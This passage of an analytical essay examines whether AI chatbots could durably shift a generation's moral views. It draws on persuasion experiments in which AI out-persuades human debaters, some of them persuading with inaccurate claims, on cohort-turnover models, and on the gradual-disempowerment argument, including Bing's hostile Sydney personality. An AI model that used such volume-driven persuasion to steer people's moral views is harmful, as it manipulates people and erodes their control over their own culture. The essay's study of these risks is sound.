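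Parents can also limit AI's influence. One Saudi parent let her children search Google on religious matters but not ask ChatGPT. She reasoned that children who find a long list of conflicting links go back to their parents, while a chatbot gives them a single answer. In the United States, Common Sense Media (2026) found in March that more than four in ten 9-to-17-year-olds said no parent had ever talked with them about AI safety. But Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) found that 85% of teenage chatbot users reported at least one such conversation in the past year. The second survey covers only older children who use chatbots, which may explain part of the difference. Conversations about safety also may not cover moral questions.

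National rules could produce differences between countries. But according to Alzahrani and Sharma, Saudi Arabia has no law specifically on AI, though one might expect strict rules there.

AI could also influence adults at the same time, which would produce a period effect instead of a cohort effect. In February 2026, 54% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used chatbots to search for information, as did 53% of those aged 30 to 49, 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 20% of those over 65, according to Pew Research Center (2026). If parents and children get the same answers and their views change together, AI will not make the young differ from their elders, and cohort replacement will not spread the change.

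A rough calculation combines the first two premises. The shift in a cohort's average is the share of people whom AI influences, times the number of points each of them moves, times the difference between the shares moving in each direction. If AI influences the 47% of teenagers who use it weekly and moves each of them by 10 points, 70% in one direction and 30% in the other, the cohort's average shifts by 1.9 points (0.47 × 10 × 0.4). If all of them moved the same way, it would shift by 4.7 points.

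Such shifts would spread slowly. If AI shifted every new cohort's average by 1.9 points and an adult life lasts 60 years, cohort replacement would move national opinion by about 0.03 points a year. Between 2002 and 2018, cohort replacement moved acceptance of same-sex relationships by about 0.5 points a year. To match that, AI would have to shift each new cohort's average by about 30 points, which would take a much stronger and more uniform influence than any researchers have measured.

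### How to detect an AI cohort effect

A change in young people's views after chatbots arrived would not show that chatbots caused it. For example, Americans' support for same-sex marriage began to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared. But most of the fall was among Republicans, and anti-gay bias, as measured by Project Implicit, had already stopped declining in 2021.

The age-period-cohort problem also makes AI's influence harder to isolate. Even if researchers found a sudden bend in the trend across birth years, something other than AI about growing up in those years could have caused it.

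Extending an earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without AI is also unreliable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue that generative AI makes cultural trends harder to forecast, because the systems researchers use to describe a culture now also influence it. The argument is theoretical but applies directly to any forecast that relies on AI to measure opinion.

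A panel that starts in childhood would be more informative, because a one-off survey cannot show whether AI use or the moral view came first. A finding on mental health illustrates the problem. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found that young people who turn to AI when in distress report worse mental health, but its head of research said the data could not show whether AI contributed or whether distressed students were more likely to use it, according to KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes preliminary research by Anne Maheux and her colleagues, which found that middle school pupils who use chatbots for companionship grow lonelier over time.

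Researchers could do the same with moral questions. They would need to start before age 9, since a third of 9-year-olds already use AI, and record each year what the children use it for and what they think of, say, same-sex marriage. If a child's views change only after she starts asking a chatbot for advice, AI becomes a more plausible cause. This would not prove that AI caused the change, because children who seek such advice may differ from others in their friends, families or curiosity, and their views might have changed anyway. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey of AI use every year (*A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI*, 2026), which will show how use changes but not whether the users' views change too.

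Staggered adoption comes closer to isolating the cause. If some schools introduce an AI tutor in 2027 and others in 2029, researchers can compare how their pupils' views change in between, as economists did with China's politics textbooks. Suppose approval of some practice rises from 50% to 56% in the early-adopting schools and from 50% to 54% in the others. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the tutor added 2 percentage points. The method avoids the age-period-cohort problem because it compares pupils of the same age and birth cohort, in the same year, who differ in their exposure to AI.

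The main difficulty is that pupils without an AI tutor at school still have chatbots on their phones. If adopting a tutor raises the share of regular users only from 50% to 70%, a 2-point difference between schools with and without one would mean that opinion among the additional users had shifted by about 10 points, assuming nobody else was affected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap between two groups when opinion is evenly split, researchers need nearly 10,000 pupils in each group, and more if they sample whole schools. Most of the national surveys above questioned between 1,000 and 1,500 people.

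Countries that restrict chatbots offer bigger contrasts in exposure, but there are few of them, and they differ from other countries in religion, schooling and politics, so their moral attitudes might have changed differently even without AI.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by choosing at random which schools get an AI tutor, just as schools were chosen at random in the Indian experiment on gender attitudes. They could also give different schools tutors from different companies. If pupils moved in the same direction whichever tutor they had, that would support premise 2. If they moved in different directions, the choice of supplier would matter more than AI itself.

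Any of these studies would have to follow the pupils into their thirties and compare them with people who first met AI as adults.

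## Whether later persuasion could undo the shift

If researchers ran those studies and found that AI had shifted a generation's moral views, whether anyone could shift them back would depend on the last two premises of the argument. Premise 4 is that later persuasion cannot move the people affected. Premise 5 is that later cohorts grow up under the same AI, or under the influence of the cohort it has already changed.

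Lasting change was rare in the GSS panels, but this is weak evidence for premise 4 because nobody was systematically trying to change those adults' minds. Experiments measure resistance to persuasion better, because researchers try to persuade a random group of people and compare them with others they left alone.

### Conversations on the doorstep

Kalla and Broockman (2019) ran such an experiment on unauthorised immigration, a subject on which Americans hold strong views, and reported it in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. They invited 217,600 registered voters in Tennessee and California to take a series of online surveys that appeared unrelated to the experiment, and 7,870 answered the first. They then randomly split these people into three groups, and canvassers from local organisations knocked on their doors in the autumn of 2018.

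With one group, the canvassers asked for the voter's opinion and listened without criticising it. They told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. They then corrected common misconceptions and explained their own view. The second group heard the same corrections and arguments without the stories. The third had a one-minute chat about another subject. Canvassers reached 2,374 people, and the researchers surveyed them again after about a week, a month, and three to six months.

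The full conversation, which lasted 11 minutes on average, raised support for policies that help immigrants by 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 at the last survey. Prejudice fell by similar amounts, though the final drop could be due to chance. The conversation without the stories had no detectable effect.

These effects are small. The average voter strongly supported 33% of the policies in the full-conversation group, compared with 29% in the unrelated-chat group. These averages include people who came to the door but declined to talk, and Kalla and Broockman estimate that the effect on those who did talk was about 50% larger. But the effects lasted through an election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border. In a second experiment, on attitudes to transgender people, the researchers showed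 everyone an opposing advertisement halfway through the follow-up surveys, and the effect was essentially the same afterwards.

Results from other field experiments are mixed. *Durably reducing transphobia*, an earlier study by the same two researchers, found that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months, and its effect was roughly twice as large. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues brought more than 500 randomly selected American voters together for a weekend to discuss five national issues. About a year later, the participants' voting intentions differed significantly from a control group's. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) tested the doorstep method on attitudes to the use of jails. Support for reform was higher after a week, but much of the gain faded after a counter-message or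 over the following six months.

So adults' views on contested moral subjects can change slightly, and the change can last for months. The method's main weakness is the labour it requires. Across Kalla and Broockman's three experiments, 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters, about 30 each. At that rate, reaching a million people would take more than 33,000 canvassers.

### Chatbots against debaters

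A chatbot can hold many conversations at once, and it now seems to be more persuasive in them than people are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited about 4,000 adults through a website that pays research participants. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted by text, usually for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI trying to raise that rating, without being told which it was. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral.

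| Persuader | Immediate effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

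The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion depended closely on the number of checkable claims in the conversation, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

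This conflicts with the doorstep result, where arguments without stories had no effect. Timing may be one reason. Hackenburg and colleagues asked for the new rating straight after the conversation, while Kalla and Broockman waited at least four days. The choice of subject may also matter. The debaters had picked the ten proposals they expected to argue for most persuasively, so the same methods would probably move people less on abortion or the morality of gay relationships.

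### What remains after some months

In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people to rate the proposals again, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had preregistered the experiments but not this follow-up.

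Two shorter follow-ups help show the course of the decline. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with chatbots for about nine minutes. *Deep canvassing using AI* tested, with 1,111 American adults, whether a chatbot could do the job of doorstep canvassers on the subject of immigration. The immediate effects were 0.13 standard deviations on prejudice and 0.15 on policy, close to those of the human canvassers. A revised version, *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, gives nearly the same figures.

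| Study | Persuader | Time since conversation | Share of the first measured effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | AI | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *Deep canvassing using AI* | AI | 5 weeks | 30–40% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Humans | 5–10 months | 5% |
| Kalla and Broockman, policy views | Humans | 3–6 months | about 70% |

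The last row may look much better than the others because Kalla and Broockman took their first measurement days after the conversation, when any quick fading was probably over. The effects that remained may be about the same size. If the ratings in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 25 points, 1.9 points would be 0.08 standard deviations, the same as the canvassers' effect on policy views at the last survey.

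The decline also seems to slow. If an effect kept losing 60% of its size every month, about 1% would be left after five months. The 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found suggests that most of a conversation's effect fades but a small part lasts. Most people drift back towards where they started, as the settled dispositions model predicts, and a few revise their views. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different chatbots and subjects.

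Persuasion that changes people's answers also may not change their behaviour. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of chatbot and conversation type, and the combinations that changed attitudes most were different from those that changed behaviour most. Campaigners might therefore restore a generation's earlier stated opinions without changing its habits.

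Premise 4 is therefore too strong. Deliberate persuasion does move adults, and some of the movement lasts for months. A weaker version still holds, that a single conversation produces a lasting shift of only a couple of points. If these shifts added up, five or six conversations would produce a lasting shift of 10 points, but nobody has tested whether they do. The campaigners would also be competing with chatbots. Someone who grew up asking a chatbot for advice may still be asking it several times a week, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that in mass persuasion the amount of exposure can matter more than how persuasive each exposure is.

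None of these experiments tests premise 4 directly, because none tried to reverse a view that AI had helped to form. Teng and colleagues came closest, since their chatbot moved some moral judgements up and others down, but they did not try to undo a shift they had caused. A direct test would try the same persuasion on adults who had used chatbots heavily as teenagers and on adults of the same age who had not.

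### Who would do the undoing

If AI is the best available persuader, using AI is the most promising way to reverse a shift that AI caused. This weakens premise 4, but it also makes the reversal depend on the people who run the AI systems.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Those with the most money, such as corporations, political campaigns and governments, could get the best systems and use them most. Even if everybody had equal access, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models will argue for. In the second case, a campaign to restore an older moral view would need the supplier's cooperation, and the supplier could be the same company whose chatbot had changed people's views. It might refuse out of conviction or to avoid controversy.

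Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals, and a campaign might be able to run its own model. People may learn from a conversation full of factual claims, but how much they learn depends on whether the claims are true, and participants in the experiments were largely unable to tell. A society that used such methods to undo a moral shift could return to its old view with no better reason than it had for the new one.

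### An illustration of turnover

Campaigners could also wait for the affected cohorts to die. The following example is invented, and it shows how long that takes.

In a simple model, a population has sixty adult cohorts of equal size, aged 20 to 79. Every year the oldest dies and a new one reaches adulthood. At the start, 40% of every cohort hold some view. AI then influences the young for 20 years, and 70% of each new cohort hold the view when they reach adulthood. After that the influence ends, and the share in new cohorts returns to 40%. Nobody changes their mind as an adult.

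| Year | New adults holding the view | Oldest adults holding the view | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 60 | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| 70 | 40% | 70% | 45% |
| 80 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The average rises by half a percentage point a year until year 20, when a third of adults belong to the altered cohorts. It then stays at 50% for 40 years, because the new cohorts and the old people they replace both hold the original view. The average starts to fall after year 60, when the altered cohorts begin to die, and is back at its original level by year 80.

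Persuasion could be quicker. At the rate of lasting change that Kiley and Vaisey found for most GSS items, removing the 10 points would take at least 20 years, even if everyone who changed moved in the same direction. A less cautious count of the same interviews roughly doubles the rate, which would halve the time. Between 2002 and 2018, Americans' acceptance of same-sex relationships rose by about 1.3 points a year within each cohort, and at that pace removing the 10 points would take about 8 years. Support for same-sex marriage has recently fallen slightly faster, by six points in four years.

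Campaigners could return the average to 40% without undoing the shift. If they lowered support by 10 points in every cohort, 60% of the altered cohorts and 30% of the others would hold the view, leaving the generations as far apart as before. Moving the altered cohorts the 30 points from 70% to 40% would take about 23 years at the faster pace and 60 years at the slower one, by which time most of these people would be dead.

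### Influence on the next cohort

The example assumes that new adults return to 40% as soon as AI stops influencing them. According to premise 5, they will not, because people in the altered cohorts become parents, teachers, journalists and legislators, and the children they raise start out with different moral attitudes. AI may also still be influencing young people.

The second example keeps the same population and the same 20 years of influence, but from year 21 new adults absorb some of their elders' shift. When the adult average is 50%, 10 points above the original level, new adults enter at 45% if they absorb half of the shift and at 50% if they absorb all of it.

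| Year | New adults absorb none of the shift | They absorb half | They absorb all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 50% | 54% | 59% |
| 80 | 40% | 46% | 55% |
| 120 | 40% | 43% | 57% |

If the young absorb all of their elders' shift, it never goes away, and the average settles at about 57%, higher than when the influence ended. It ends up higher because the altered cohorts are the youngest adults in year 20 and have 40 years or more to influence others, while the older people who never changed are dying. If the young absorb only half, the shift keeps growing for a time and then fades, with about 3 of the 10 points left a century after the AI's influence ended. So whether a shift becomes permanent depends on how much of it each generation absorbs from the one before.

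In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the best-known argument that AI could strengthen this sort of feedback. They are concerned with more than moral views, and argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any machine seizing power.

On culture, they observe that ideas have always needed people to carry them. Ideas that helped a community tended to spread as it flourished, and ideas that ruined a community often disappeared with it, which roughly limited how harmful ideas could become. AI is the first technology that could write, spread and select ideas itself, so an idea could persist because AI systems reproduce it easily, even if it does people no good.

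The feedback arises because AI output ends up in the training data of later systems. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and the posts and articles became training data. A few lines of prompting could then get other companies' models to behave similarly.

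AI could shift a cohort's moral views, the cohort would write books, posts and school lessons that reflect them, and the next model would learn from that material and pass the views on to the next cohort. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop, in which AI learns from data about people, influences their behaviour and so shapes the data it learns from next. The paper also cites mathematical models in which a few artificial agents with fixed behaviour are enough to stabilise cooperation in a group whose other members adapt. A chatbot that gave the same moral advice for decades might similarly have an outsized effect, because it would influence people without being influenced in return. But those models are about cooperation, not moral opinion, and the paper presents the topic as a programme for research.

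According to Kulveit and colleagues, the obvious remedies could fail too. People might try to use the state to protect their culture, but companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Habits can also make AI hard to avoid, because once much of a society's conversation passes through it, a family that opts out loses contact with others.

There are considerable objections to premise 5. The simplest is that children do not copy their elders faithfully. If they did, cohorts would never differ, and cohort replacement could not shift attitudes. Americans who grew up in the 1970s and 1980s had parents and teachers who mostly disapproved of same-sex relationships, but they came to accept them anyway. Mannheim's idea of "fresh contact" allows for this.

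Germany is a harder test, because the Nazi state had deliberately changed the attitudes of a whole generation. People who grew up under the Nazis became parents and teachers after the war, yet Voigtländer and Voth found that the Germans born after them were much less anti-Semitic. The older generation passed on far less than its full shift in attitudes. But this followed a military defeat and a change of regime, and we can't count on a similar interruption.

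Kulveit and colleagues give some of the counterarguments themselves. People can deliberately steer their culture through education, criticism and rules about what gets published. Companies now usually adjust their chatbots to keep the Sydney personality from reappearing, so in the paper's example, people noticed the loop and interrupted it. A company can also retrain a chatbot in a few months, while a country needs decades to replace its teachers. In this respect, an AI that taught the young something regrettable would be easier to correct than a generation of adults who did the same, provided the people in charge of it wanted to correct it.

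That condition is the strongest remaining argument for premise 5. The people who decide whether to retrain the AI may belong to the cohort it has already changed, so they may see nothing to correct. Guilbeault and colleagues describe AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture. If a chatbot had helped to form public opinion, a company that checked the chatbot's moral advice against that opinion would find a close match.

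### Three senses of "cannot be undone"

Some people would say that a moral shift is legitimate only if a society can reverse it, because otherwise the society could not correct a mistake. What this requires depends on what "cannot be undone" means.

Saying that the shift can't be undone can mean that nobody could persuade the same people to go back. Premise 4 uses this sense, which is far too strict as a test of legitimacy. In the 1970s and 1980s, cohort replacement produced most of white Americans' turn against laws banning interracial marriage. Many of the young people behind that change could probably never be talked into supporting such laws, and few would call the change illegitimate for that reason.

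Parents who teach a child honesty, or a religion, hope the lesson will last, and most would be alarmed if a stranger could remove it in a 14-minute conversation. Children have to start with some values, and any values they are taught will leave a trace. Anyone who objects to AI merely because its influence lasts must object to parents and schools as well.

This reply is convincing but limited, because AI could differ from an ordinary upbringing in other ways. Millions of families teach slightly different lessons, so their mistakes partly cancel out, and a child who comes to doubt what she learned at home can find other views nearby. If a few companies gave most children the same advice, there would be less of that variety. Parents also usually know the child, and she knows who they are and roughly what they believe. Nazi schooling had lasting effects too, but people object to it because a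 state with a monopoly taught children to hate. So the complaint that AI's influence would last is weaker than complaints about what AI teaches, who controls it and whether children hear anything else.

"Cannot be undone" can also mean that nobody can bring up later cohorts differently. The effects of an ordinary upbringing can be undone in this sense, because a woman with strict parents can be lenient with her own children. So can the shift in the first turnover example, although it takes 80 years to disappear. A shift caused by AI could not be undone if the same systems went on teaching every new cohort and parents, schools and governments could neither change them nor do without them. It is more reasonable to require that later cohorts can be brought up differently than that a generation can change its own mind, and people can check the first requirement in advance. They can ask today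 whether a school can switch to a different AI tutor, who can alter a chatbot's moral advice, and whether a family can manage without one. To find out whether a generation will ever change its mind, they would have to wait for most of its lifetime.

If the shift were irreversible in the strongest sense, neither changing minds nor replacing cohorts could ever undo it. The society would have lost the ability to correct its moral mistakes, even ones it had come to recognise, and the demand for reversibility is hard to reject in that case. Kulveit and colleagues think an effectively irreversible loss is possible, but the loss they expect is of people's influence over their society, and a particular moral opinion could come or go in the meantime. The survey record contains no example of a moral shift that was permanent in this sense. Americans became less accepting of same-sex relationships, then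 much more accepting, and recently a little less so.

A shift can also last because nobody wants to reverse it. Hardly any Americans campaign to take the vote away from women, but this doesn't show that they have lost the ability to. A generation that got its moral views from AI would judge those views by standards the AI had helped to form, and might be content with them. A rule requiring shifts to be reversible would not help in that case, because the people entitled to go back would see no reason to.
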